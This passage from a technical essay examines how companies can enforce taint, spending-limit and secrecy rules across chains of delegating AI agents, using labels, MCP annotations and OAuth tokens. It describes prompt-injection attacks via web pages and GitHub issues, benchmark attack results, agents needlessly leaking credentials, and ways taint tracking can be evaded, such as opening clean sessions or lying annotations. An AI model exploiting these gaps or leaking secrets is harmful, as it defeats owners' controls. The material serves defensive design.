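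An uneven split is better if A guesses correctly which seller B's agent will pay first. With 300 euros at C and 200 at D, the first payment goes through and the second fails, as rule (3) requires. But A would have to know the order before the handover, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's sequence of tool calls isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on what the model reads as it works.

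Databases that keep copies of one counter in several data centers face the same problem. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) treats the distance between a counter and its limit as a stock of rights. A counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10 has 30 rights, and three copies can hold 10 each. A copy with enough rights updates the counter without contacting the others. A copy with too few either rejects the update or obtains more rights from another copy.

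In the purchase, C could obtain 50 euros of allowance from D and make the 300-euro payment. D would have 200 euros left and would refuse the second payment. This is the result rule (3) requires. However, C would have to contact a company it may not know exists and trust that company's count. This problem doesn't arise between copies of a database, which have a single owner.

Whoever gives away part of an allowance must stop spending that part. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns by AI agents, includes a library that makes the compiler reject any program that reuses a budget after splitting it. No single compiler checks both C's and D's code, so each would have to record the transfer and abide by it.

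The alternative is a live query. A keeps the only total, and C and D must ask A before each payment. If C asks to spend 300 euros, A approves and adds 300 to its total. If D then asks to spend 300, A refuses, because the total would reach 600 and the limit is 500. A must record the amount in the same step as it approves the payment. If A only reported how much was left, C and D could ask at the same moment, A would tell each of them 500, and both would pay. A can decide alone only because it learns of every payment that counts toward the limit, so one server that pays without asking makes its total wrong.

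A live query adds delay and makes payments depend on A. Balegas and colleagues put the delay for coordination between distant data centers at up to hundreds of milliseconds, which matters for a web application but hardly for an agent that has spent minutes comparing offers. The dependence on A is more serious, because nobody can pay while A's service is down.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that no design avoids this dependence. Suppose that 300 euros remain in a shared pot and C loses contact with everyone else. C cannot tell whether D has just spent the money. Paying would break the limit if D has spent it, and refusing would block a legitimate payment if D has not. C can safely spend while cut off only if part of the limit already belongs to it alone.

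The two methods can work together. A could give C and D 100 euros each and keep 300 itself. C and D could then make small payments without a query, and for its 300-euro payment C would ask A for another 200. That would leave A and D with 100 each, which together is too little for D's payment of 300.

With either method, payments whose outcome is unknown can still break the limit. Suppose A has approved C's 300 euros, C starts the payment, and the confirmation gets lost. After a minute, A's software stops waiting and returns the 300 to the pot. D then requests and receives 300, but C's payment completes after all, so the task has spent 600 euros although every calculation looked right. Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain amount charged until somebody proves that the payment succeeded or failed, or until the owner permanently writes it off. They checked the design with a formal model and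 with experiments that deliberately crashed processes, but not with real payment providers. The design also assumes that the software holding the allowances is honest.

### Four ways to give C what it needs

The option with the least overhead is to arrange the work so that C needs no history. A delegates a task only while the task is untainted. This works well for rule (2) because A can withhold the ceiling from B. B collects offers and returns them, and A compares them with the ceiling, which takes an extra exchange and some work by A's own agent. The approach helps much less with rule (1), because B has to look at sellers' pages before it can buy anything. The taint therefore arises after the handover, and a ban on passing tainted tasks to payment servers would stop every purchase.

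Kravchenko and colleagues relax the ban by using disposable copies of the agent. A copy reads the web page and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as one name from a list of approved sellers, while the main agent never sees the page. Malicious content on the page can still hijack the copy and make it choose the wrong seller from the list. In the team's own tests, agents under this system completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of their work, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected runs.

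A second option is to send a summary, namely the automaton's state. B's request to C would include "tainted: yes" and "spent so far: 300". The message stays small and C needs little new software, but C has to accept B's calculation. It cannot recompute the state or apply a rule that nobody anticipated when B prepared the summary. For example, C cannot tell from "tainted: yes" whether the outside text came from a government office or a stranger. A summary of the total is also safe only while payments happen one at a time. If B pays through C and D at once, both receive the same total, which omits the other's payment.

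B could instead send the records, and C would run its own automaton over them. This lets C check the order of events and apply its own rules. For example, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that stores events from several agents and tools as a graph of what caused what, and a rule can require that the call's causal history contains an approval. But records grow with the task, C has to understand B's names for events, and a record with a gap still cannot prove that something never happened. Sending records also conflicts with A2A's principle that agents keep their internal steps private.

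The last option is to send C a reference, such as a task number and A's address, so that C can query A when it needs an answer. The live query for the total works this way. The answers are as current as A's own information, and A can change its rules without informing every server. However, C must be able to reach A, and each must be able to verify the other's identity. A also knows only what other companies report to it. It could answer questions about the total because every payment requires its permission, but it would not know that B's agent had read a web page unless B told it.

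A can use different options for different rules. In the purchase, A could withhold the ceiling for rule (2), have B send C and D one bit for rule (1), and answer live queries for rule (3). C would then rely on B's honesty for the taint bit but not for the total.

### What the history reveals

An action history also contains business information. A record of B's work would show C which sellers B considered, what they charged and what A wanted to buy. Even the identity of the first party in the chain can be sensitive, because many brokers do not tell their suppliers who the customer is.

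The running total needs as much protection as the price ceiling. If C learns that the task has 200 euros left and tells the seller this to explain a refusal, the seller knows how much it can ask for, which rule (2) was meant to prevent. The split allowance has the same weakness, since each server can read its share of the limit from its own allowance.

A yes-or-no answer from A reveals less, but C can work out the remaining amount by asking repeatedly. If nothing limits its inquiries, C can ask whether 250 euros remain, then 125 or 375 depending on the answer, and so on. Nine questions are enough to find the amount to the nearest euro. A can make this harder by limiting the number of questions per task, or by reserving the money each time it answers yes and allowing few cancellations.

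Companies that shared computer systems faced this conflict long before agents. In *Limiting Data Exposure in Monitoring Multi-domain Policy Conformance*, Montanari, Huh and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest set of facts that two organizations must exchange to detect a violation. In their example, no critical service may run on a physical computer that is sending malicious traffic. The cloud customer knows which of its virtual machines run critical services. The provider knows which computer hosts each virtual machine and which computers are sending malicious traffic. The provider combines its two facts and tells the customer only that a particular virtual machine is on such a computer, so the layout of its data center stays private.

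The team went further with secure two-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result from private inputs without showing them to each other. The provider then shares its fact only if the customer holds a matching one. This reaches the minimum for rules that combine two facts, but for longer rules the organizations still have to exchange intermediate results. B could use the same method to compare its total with C's requested amount without showing C the total, although C would have to trust the total that B enters.

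Even the pattern of messages reveals information. In Montanari and colleagues' system, a request suggests that the sender has already found half of a violation, and the number of comparisons reveals how many events an organization has. They proposed hiding both by adding random requests and made-up events that can never match. In the purchase, A learns from C's query that B is about to pay through C, even if the payment never takes place.

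## Labelling data and agreeing what the labels mean

B can report that a task has read outside text only if B's software marked the text when it came in. Microsoft's three steps (labelling data, passing the labels on and checking them before each call) are part of an established method called information-flow control. One organization can do all of this in its own software, but when data moves from A to B, the two companies also have to agree on what the labels mean and who may change them.

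### Two kinds of label and how they combine

The part of a label that covers trust is called the integrity label, and the part that covers secrecy is called the confidentiality label. The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and the simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret". When several parties are involved, a list of permitted readers, as in Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor, is more useful than "public" or "secret".

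Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state the combination rule exactly. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and the reader lists intersect, so only parties who may read every input may read the result. With ⊔ for "combined with":

(trusted, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (untrusted, {B, C, D}) = (untrusted, {B, C})

Any two labels have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both, which makes the set of labels a join-semilattice. Combining labels this way gives the same result whatever the order of the inputs and however many times each is counted, which helps when several companies send reports about one task. For the same reason, labels cannot enforce rule (3), which needs a total that would be wrong if a payment were counted twice.

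Two checks use the labels. Software allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. It allows a message only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader. In the purchase, the labels look like this:

| Data in B's task | Integrity | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's order for brake pads | trusted | A, B, sellers, payment servers |
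| A's price ceiling | trusted | A, B |
| Web page with part prices | untrusted | everyone |
| Anything B's model writes after reading all three | untrusted | A, B |

When B's agent tries to pay 300 euros through C, the request is untrusted, so under rule (1) a person has to approve it. The request also fails the confidentiality check, because C is not a permitted reader. B's model had the ceiling in its context when it wrote the amount, so the amount might reveal something about the ceiling. Even the order, which rule (2) exempts, can go out only if B's software copies it from A's message. If the model retypes the order, the new text gets the label in the last row.

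Applied strictly, then, the labels block the purchase. For it to go ahead, somebody has to deliberately raise the payment's trust level, which is called endorsement, and somebody has to let C read it, which is called declassification. Most of the engineering in label systems aims to reduce how often these two steps are needed and to control who takes them.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that keeps some tool results out of the model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague over Slack. The model calls the mail tool, receives the name `#read_emails_0`, and passes that name to the messaging tool. The emails are untrusted, but no untrusted text influenced the decision to send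 them or the choice of recipient. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message body.

Sometimes the next step depends on the content, for example when the agent must check whether an email contains a meeting request. A second model without tools then reads the variable and answers in a fixed form, like the disposable copies in Kravchenko and colleagues' system. FIDES adds the form to the label and ranks forms by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no answers through a choice from a list to free text. A policy may let an untrusted yes or no affect an action but refuse an untrusted paragraph, because a yes-or-no answer gives planted text control of only one bit. The policy's author has in effect endorsed short answers in advance. Whether one bit is harmless depends on the question, and it is not harmless when untrusted text determines the answer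 to "has the manager approved this payment?"

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attack in its environment and used GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted 20 successes against the basic agent and three against FIDES, but the team inspected these by hand and rejected them because, for example, a policy had blocked the attack or the message it allowed was harmless.

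The checks prevent agents from completing many ordinary tasks. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed 84 percent of its tasks without checks and 42 percent with them. FIDES completed 50 percent with checks, and using the reasoning model o1 widened its lead over the basic agent from 8 to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, so a current one would probably lose fewer tasks. Any model will still lose some, because many banking tasks consist of reading a file and doing what it says, which the policy is meant to stop. B's job of reading a seller's page and then paying the seller has the same problem.

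The zero result has two weaknesses. First, AgentDojo has no labels, so the team marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. Someone labelling real data would not know in advance where the attacks will be. The method counted the amounts of incoming bank transfers as trusted, although outsiders choose them. Second, the tested version left out the fixed answer forms, which the team found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the result does not show how well those forms withstand attack.

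FIDES trusts the user, the model, the agent's configuration and the tool descriptions. It assumes that an attacker can only alter data the tools fetch and observe the effects of some calls. These assumptions suit a company using its own tools, but in the purchase C writes the description of `send_payment`, which FIDES would trust. FIDES also controls only direct flows of data. If B's agent contacts only sellers whose prices are below the ceiling, the labels do not stop an observer from learning something from which sellers it contacts.

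### Labels in MCP messages and at a gateway

In the prototypes that Microsoft built on this work, labels travel in the `_meta` part of MCP calls and results. A label can cover a whole message or any part of it. In that format, B's approved payment might carry these labels (the values are invented):

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": {
      "integrity": "untrusted",
      "confidentiality": ["company-a", "company-b", "company-c"]
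    },
    "$.arguments.payee": {
      "integrity": "trusted",
      "confidentiality": "public"
    }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign stands for the whole call, and its label applies to every part without a label of its own. Here the payee has a better label because B's software took the payee from A's list of approved sellers.

Servers can publish a policy with each tool in the same way, written in a language the client's policy engine can run. GitHub's MCP server has an optional feature that labels data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private repositories as private and trusted. For servers without labels, Microsoft offers an open-source gateway, but somebody has to write a labelling function for every tool and write or choose a policy. Microsoft describes all this as prototypes and gives no measurements.

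*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a gateway that needs far fewer labels. The developer or administrator labels tools, not individual pieces of data. Each tool gets one confidentiality level, high or low, for what it reads and another for what it writes. A tool can also list the network addresses, files and programs it needs. The gateway keeps one level for the whole session, updates it after each tool call, and checks every call against it.

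Ntousakis tried this on the GitHub attack in which an issue in a public repository contains a planted request for private data. Listing the public issues sets the session to low, so the gateway blocks the agent when the planted text leads it to open a private repository. This stops the attack, but the same rule would also block an employee who wants the agent to read a public issue and then fix the private code it concerns. Ordinary confidentiality control would let the agent read private data and forbid only the later public comment. "Low" in SAMOS seems to also mean untrusted, a conflation that FIDES avoids by using two separate labels.

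A single label per tool also fails when one tool reads both public and private repositories, as GitHub's file reader does. Ntousakis suggests either making the tool return the level with each result or splitting it in two. The first fix means labelling data again. SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly. The thesis evaluates it only on this case and gives no figures for blocked attacks or lost tasks.

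### Credentials that spread without an attacker

Confidentiality labels matter even when nobody is attacking. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents move passwords and access keys from one place to another during routine work. The team gave each agent eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a command shell, and planted invented credentials in realistic formats in the data. No server was malicious, and no text contained hostile instructions. The agents did jobs such as copying a project or writing a deployment script. Every credential was a unique string, so the team could find leaks by searching for it in whatever the agent later wrote elsewhere.

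An agent told to copy everything in a folder has to copy any credentials in it. Before the runs, the team separated jobs like this from those where the agent could have left the credentials out, such as writing a report or a summary. Two outsiders later sorted all 147 jobs independently and agreed on 138.

GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 51 of the 63 runs where the job required it and in 39 of the 288 runs (13.5 percent) where it did not. Among the five models, the rate of needless copying ranged from 11.5 percent for GPT-5.2 to 41.3 percent for MiniMax-M2.7, which also completed the most jobs. The benchmark has 3,615 runs in total.

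Leakage varied more with the route the data took than with the choice of model. Counting needed and needless copies together, GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 29 of 39 runs that moved data from a browser into local files or databases, but in 1 of 39 that turned files into documentation. The team's explanation is that a database query can leave out the password column, whereas a browser returns the whole page and the agent has to remove the secrets itself. This matters for a sourcing agent like B's, which spends most of its time in a browser.

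Instructions helped some models a great deal. A detailed prompt with examples cut GPT-5.4's needless copying from 13.9 to 0.3 percent, and the agent completed about as many jobs as before. A brief privacy reminder did little for any model, and even with the detailed prompt, MiniMax-M2.7 copied credentials in 27 percent of its runs. A company can test how its own agent responds to such a prompt, but it can't write another company's prompts and may not know which model that company uses.

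The team also tried a guard outside the model that blocks writes containing known credentials. In 39 pairs of browser runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of runs with a leak fell from 79.5 to 51.3 percent. The trial was small, with a single pass over each job, and the two sets of runs used slightly different code.

The benchmark detects only verbatim copies of a credential, or of a core of at least ten characters. It misses anything encoded, paraphrased or summarized, so the rates understate the exposure. When a language model reviewed 150 runs that the search had passed as clean, it flagged 8 percent for disclosing something sensitive. The gap is tolerable for access keys, because a key with a character missing is useless, but it would be serious for A's price ceiling. If B's agent writes "we can't go much above three hundred", a search for the exact figure will miss it. A label on the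 whole context covers that sentence, but also many harmless ones.

### Labels with owners

In all the systems described so far, one administrator decides what the labels mean. The purchase has no such administrator, and both A and B have secrets in it. B's agent might compare offers using A's price ceiling and B's own list of supplier discounts, which A is not supposed to see.

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for this situation. Their own example is a tax preparer who works on a customer's private figures with a database that is the preparer's trade secret. A label consists of several policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers whom that owner permits. For B's data the labels are:

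- price ceiling: {A: A, B}
- supplier discounts: {B: B}
- comparison of offers: {A: A, B; B: B}

The result of the comparison keeps both policies, and a party may read it only if every owner permits it. At first, only B can. To send the result to A, B adds A to the readers in its own policy, making the label {A: A, B; B: A, B}. B can't give a seller access, because A's policy doesn't list one and only A, or a program with authority to act for A, can change that policy. Each company can therefore make its own decisions without the other's approval, but can't give away the other's secret. Later versions of the model handle integrity in the same way, with lists of permitted writers.

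Myers and Liskov intended for a compiler to check most information flows before a program runs. That doesn't work for an agent whose model chooses each step as it goes, but their labels suit such an agent well because software can combine and check them at run time.

Something must still enforce the model's labels on each machine. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) presents DStar, which does this for machines that do not fully trust one another. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which handles all labelled traffic to and from the network. A label is a set of categories, and anyone can create a category. A category's name contains the public key of its creator's exporter, so two companies can't pick the same name by accident and any machine can verify who controls the category.

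In the purchase, A would create a category for the ceiling and sign a certificate that lets B's exporter receive data in it. If a program on B's machine then tried to send the labelled data to C, B's exporter would refuse because it would find no certificate for C. Each exporter also translates between the network's categories and the labels its own operating system uses, so the machines can run different operating systems.

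DStar requires no machine that everyone trusts. An attacker who takes over B's machine obtains only the data that others have entrusted to B. But A must still trust B with that data, because a dishonest exporter at B could remove the label and send the ceiling anywhere. Certificates let A choose whom to trust but don't show whether B deserves that trust. DStar also depends on an operating system that tracks labels for every program, and few companies are likely to adopt one just to take part in a purchase.

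### Translating one company's labels into another's

Without shared categories, the companies have to translate each other's labels. Suppose B sorts its data into "public", "partner" and "internal", where "partner" data may go to any company with a contract and "internal" data stays with B's staff. A sends B the ceiling, which only A and B may read. Labelling it "partner" would be wrong because some of B's partners are sellers, whom A excludes. "Internal" is safe because it limits access to B's staff, whom A allows.

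A translation of a confidentiality label is safe if everyone who may read the data under the new label could also read it under the old one. Combining safely translated items is also safe, because anyone who may read the result must be allowed to read each item under B's labels, and therefore under A's. If B had only the labels "public" and "partner", no safe translation would exist and B should refuse the data.

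Safe translation tends to make labels stricter each time data passes between organizations. If B labels a figure from A "internal", B's software will not return it to A, even though the figure is A's own. B can fix this by keeping A's original label next to its own, as an owner's policy stays attached to data in Myers and Liskov's model. B then checks both labels, and a person at B can relax B's label without changing A's.

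Trust labels are harder to translate between companies than secrecy labels, because "trusted" reflects one company's judgement. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository trusted, which is reasonable for a company's own code. But a private repository at B can contain text that an employee pasted from a seller's website. If B labels that file "trusted" and A accepts the label, outside text enters A's systems marked as trusted.

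Costa and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this, in which the integrity label is the set of everyone who may have written the data. Combining two labels takes their union, so a comparison based on A's order and two sellers' pages has the label {A, seller 1, seller 2}. A can then decide whether it trusts those writers. However, the label reveals B's sources, which B may regard as a business secret.

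Lists of readers or writers must also use names that mean the same thing to both sides. The confidentiality labels in Microsoft's example call contain the identifiers of individual users, which a server outside that company's directory may be unable to look up. For the purchase, company names would be enough. A and B could agree in advance on a very small set of labels, with one for outside text and one for data that only they may read, and treat any label they do not recognize as the strictest one. The few distinctions that A's rules use are easier to agree on than either company's full scheme.

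### Who may raise trust or lower secrecy

Under the owner model, only A may declassify the ceiling, and only B may declassify its supplier discounts. Endorsement is a little different because it means accepting a risk. A's rule (1) protects A's money, so a person at A has to endorse the payment. Approval from B's manager may satisfy B's rules but not A's. C may have its own rule against fraudulent payees, which A's approval would not override.

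An endorsement should also cover as little as possible. If the person at A approves a payment of 300 euros to Parts Direct, only that request becomes trusted, but the task stays tainted. Approving the web page instead would clear everything B's agent derives from it, including later payments the person has never seen.

Planted text could also persuade the agent that a seller needs to know the ceiling, and the agent might then release it using its legitimate power to declassify. Robust declassification is the principle that untrusted data must not influence a decision to release a secret. Microsoft's example policy for a tool that posts to a chat channel follows this principle. It allows the call if the agent's context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content, and otherwise a person decides.

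This stops prompt injection, but it would not enforce A's rule (2). Under the policy, an agent that has read the ceiling and no outside text may send it to anyone, because a release from a trusted context is assumed to be intentional. Costa and colleagues note that models misread instructions and make needless tool calls even when all their data is trusted. To protect the ceiling, A needs the confidentiality check to apply in every context, and B would have to run a policy that A wrote or at least approved.

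### How A should label what B returns

The finished order that B returns needs a label before A's agent reads it. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns in its guidance on MCP about agents that accept another agent's output as valid without checking it.

For a tool, Costa and colleagues combine the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read. A cannot do the same for B's artifact because A2A is designed to hide what B read, so A should label the artifact as untrusted. For confidentiality, A should assume that everything it sent may reappear in the artifact. If B received the ceiling, only A and B may read the artifact, and any restriction B adds shortens the list of readers. For tools without labels, Microsoft similarly recommends treating all arguments as if they flow into the result.

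The labels B attaches are unproven claims, so A can use them to make its own label stricter but should ignore a "trusted" mark unless it has a separate reason to rely on B's software.

This leaves A with an untrusted document that it needs for paying an invoice or scheduling a delivery. A's software can put the document in a variable, as FIDES does, and extract only fields of a fixed form, such as a seller from A's own list, an amount and a delivery date. Where possible, it should check each field against a second source, for instance the amount against a receipt received directly from C. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers should also limit how many it takes from the same untrusted document, because twenty of them can encode about a million different messages.

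### SEP-1913, a proposal for labels in MCP

MCP has no standard labels for data, but it has a proposal for them. SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", comes from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. (An SEP is a formal proposal to change MCP.) MCP's existing hints describe tools, whereas SEP-1913 marks the data in results and requests. Morrow, posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, listed five annotations for results:

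| Field | What it marks |
| --- | --- |
| `sensitiveHint` | how sensitive the data is: low, medium or high |
| `privateHint` | private data |
| `openWorldHint` | data from outside sources |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | signs of an attack in the data |
| `attribution` | where the data came from |

A server can separately annotate each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits. Requests also carry annotations, which let a client report what data its session has already received.

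*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) summarizes the propagation rules. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never falls, a yes-or-no flag stays on once any result has set it, and the list of sources only grows. These are the combination rules of a label system that takes the maximum for sensitivity, "or" for flags and set union for sources.

In the purchase, B's session would be labelled highly sensitive and private when its agent reads the ceiling, and reading the web page would set `openWorldHint`. If B's client attached these values to its payment request, C would learn that the task had involved reading outside text, which is the bit that rule (1) needs. The attribution list would help an auditor, but it would also show C where B had been shopping.

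The five fields express rule (2) less well because none of them lists permitted readers. "Readable by A and B" becomes just "private". A permitted message to A and a forbidden message to a seller then carry the same flag, and the receiver would have to guess whose privacy it protects.

SEP-1913 is meant to work with SEP-1862, another of Morrow's proposals, which would let a client send a tool's name and intended arguments to the server before a call and receive annotations for that particular use. For a file tool that can delete things, the server could then report that a particular call only reads. But if the arguments contain the ceiling, the server receives it before the client knows whether sending it is safe, so a client should run its own confidentiality check before it asks.

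The main objection, as with tool hints, is that an untrusted server can lie. A malicious search server can return a page full of planted instructions and leave `openWorldHint` off. The replies to this objection are meant to limit how much depends on the server being honest.

One response is to weigh annotations by their source. Model Context Protocol (2026), in its March review of tool hints, adds that annotations need not be fully trustworthy if a policy engine compares them with other signals, but acknowledges that in practice most clients treat installing a server as the only trust decision. Weighing annotations by source helps little with the purchase, because C is neither A's own server nor an unknown one from the internet.

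Other replies propose ways to verify the annotations. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests that a curated registry compare a server's annotations with its code. That works for software a company downloads and runs, but C can change the code on its own machines after the check. Dumbris, whose article promotes a proxy for MCP, proposes that the proxy watch what a tool does and infer the annotations. But a proxy outside C's server can't see which websites the server consults before it answers.

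The review also proposes testing whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is useful only if it is true is a contract, and it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. By this test, a warning of taint can be a hint, but an assurance that a task is clean has to be a contract, which SEP-1913's annotations cannot provide by themselves.

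The proposal dates from November 2025 and in July 2026 was still a draft, a status that means it has a sponsor. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the interest group that discusses it can only make recommendations and has yet to settle whether results should carry annotations. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, submitted a first Python implementation in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a demonstration clinic server and an example in which several agents must not leak data. Its annotations also cover kinds of data such as health or financial records, possible destinations and the severity of outcomes. These annotations differ from Morrow's original list, so a company that adopts the fields now should expect them to change.

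### What a session is now

SEP-1913's rules apply "within a session", but the July 2026 revision removed sessions from MCP. The reason for the rules remains. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". No single tool needs to supply all three, so Model Context Protocol treats the risk as a property of the session. B's task combines the ceiling, the web page and a channel to the sellers. A rule therefore still needs some boundary within which to consider events together.

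Little has changed for the program that runs the agent. GitHub Copilot CLI keeps a label for the model's context, which exists whether or not the protocol has sessions. The change is harder for a gateway. SAMOS starts a session when a client connects to a server, an event that no longer occurs under the new revision. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, points out that applications may still store their own state, so a gateway could keep a label per user or per agent. A label per user would soon mark everything that the user's agents do as sensitive, because the label is never lowered. A label per conversation needs an identifier that the agent cannot change at will, which rules out a handle that the model passes along or an unsigned trace id.

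The rule that sensitivity never falls also depends on who may open a new session. If B's agent can open one with clean labels, it can drop its taint before it makes a payment. An agent can also lose its taint by accident if it saves notes about a web page to a file and reads them the next day in a new session. Costa and colleagues' model covers that case by keeping labels on stored data. When a tool writes to storage, the stored item takes on the combined label of the call and whatever the tool read, and a later session that opens the file inherits that label.

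It is sometimes legitimate to start a session without carrying over earlier labels. Ntousakis suggests that an agent in a highly confidential session could get public information through a separate agent with its own low-confidentiality session. This keeps the sessions separate only if the question contains no secrets and the answer returns with its own label.

For the purchase, the sensible boundary is A's whole task, from the first handover to the last payment. B would have to link every conversation, stored note and helper agent it uses for the task to one identifier from A. If B opened a session without that identifier, payments from that session would reach C with clean labels, and C could not tell them from an unrelated customer's payments.

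## Putting history claims into delegated tokens

Labels in a message's metadata are unsigned, so C cannot tell who wrote them. But B already has to send C a credential with every payment, and C checks who issued it. If that credential also contained A's limits and the relevant facts about earlier steps, C would receive both in a form it can verify, without a new field in A2A or MCP.

Such a credential is a delegated token because it lets B act on authority from A. Several formats exist or are close to becoming internet standards. All protect their contents with cryptography, but they differ in who can rewrite those contents between A and C.

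### Token exchange and its list of earlier agents

An OAuth token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed document made up of claims, such as whom the token stands for and when it expires. A company's authorization server issues its tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) defines how a program exchanges one token for another at an authorization server. The new token can name both the party whose authority it carries, in the `sub` claim, and the agent using that authority, in the `act` ("actor") claim. Agents that held the authority earlier are nested inside `act`, one within another.

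Suppose B hands the payments to E, a fifth company's agent. E's token for C could then contain these claims (the names are invented):

```json
{
  "sub": "purchasing.company-a.example",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent.company-e.example",
    "act": { "sub": "sourcing.company-b.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, E, and the inner one identifies B. This restores A's identity, which A2A loses after one hop.

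Under Section 4.1 of the standard, C may base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as B in the inner entry, are informational, so C may log B's name but may not refuse a payment because of it. If A had a rule that no payment may pass through B, C could not use this list to enforce it and still follow the standard.

The restriction makes sense because the standard does not require B or E to sign their own entries. C can verify only the signature of the authorization server that issued the last token, and that server could have left B out. The standard also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges its token twice should appear once or twice, so the number of entries may not match the number of hops.

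Several people are trying to make the list dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the path. It distinguishes paths that are only declared from verified ones, and full disclosure from partial. Partial disclosure matters to a broker like B that doesn't want its suppliers to know its customers. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way in existing specifications to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Both are individual proposals.

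Even a perfect list would contain only names, with no record of the web page that B's agent read or the 300 euros the agent has already spent. The standard's `may_act` claim doesn't describe the past either, because it covers who may become the actor next.

### From one company's tokens to another's

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a token that can carry more than names. It accompanies one request through all the programs that handle it inside a company. When a request arrives from outside, the program that receives it exchanges the caller's access token for a transaction token signed by the company's token service. One claim, `tctx`, holds details that must not change as the request moves between programs. In the draft's example, these are an order for 100 Microsoft shares and the customer's VIP status, which the token service looked up itself.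 Every program must pass the token on unmodified, so the last one can verify how many shares the customer ordered even if an attacker controls a program in between.

B could use transaction tokens internally. Each token has a unique identifier that every program can log, which would link the web page and the two payments in B's own records. But C must not accept B's tokens, because the draft makes a token valid only inside the trust domain it names.

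The fixed contents are also a poor fit for history, because a token that B's service issues for a clean task still marks the task as clean after the agent opens a web page. B's software would have to get a new token, and the old one would stay valid until it expired. The draft reduces this risk by keeping lifetimes to minutes or less. Separately, it requires recipients to ignore claims they do not recognize, so a program that does not recognize taint claims would let the payment through.

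The working group has agreed on the text and plans to submit it for approval in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the agent's identity to these tokens through the `act` claim.

For handovers between companies, there is a more advanced draft. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older way of presenting a signed grant. B would pay through C as follows:

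1. B's agent gives its current token to B's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to C's authorization server.
2. B's server checks the request and returns a signed grant.
3. The agent presents the grant to C's authorization server.
4. C's server verifies the grant with B's public key and issues an access token for the payment server.
5. The agent calls `send_payment` with that access token.

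The two companies must already trust each other's authorization servers, which usually means they have exchanged public keys. A and B would go through the same steps before B starts work.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues state their goal in terms similar to a history-dependent rule. The server that decides on a request needs to know who started it, what that party authorized and, optionally, which other servers the request has already called. But each authorization server along the way may add, change or remove claims, and the draft does not define their format.

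This freedom is useful because one company may know a user as "johndoe" and another as "doe.john". A bank may also tell a payment gateway that a customer's transaction limit is 10,000 dollars but remove the claim that the customer has a premium account, because the gateway doesn't need it. By the same reasoning, B's server could remove the claim that the task has read outside text.

C also cannot check what A originally wrote. The draft recommends addressing each grant to a single authorization server, so that B's server cannot present A's grant to C's server. This prevents misuse, but C then receives only B's version of A's limits, signed by B.

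In August, the document was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard. The IETF, which maintains the internet's technical standards, notes strong support for the work and lists many implementations, including version 26.5 of the login server Keycloak. The document's method is probably the most practical way to carry a history claim from B to C, provided that C trusts B's word and the two agree on what the claim means.

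### Tokens that the holder can narrow

A JWT cannot change once its issuer has signed it, so an agent that wants to pass on less authority than it holds must ask an authorization server for a new token. Two other kinds of token let the holder do this narrowing, called attenuation, without contacting anyone.

Macaroons, introduced in 2014, use a shared secret key and a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a key and a text. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with its secret key K and an identifier, and each holder may add a condition, or caveat:

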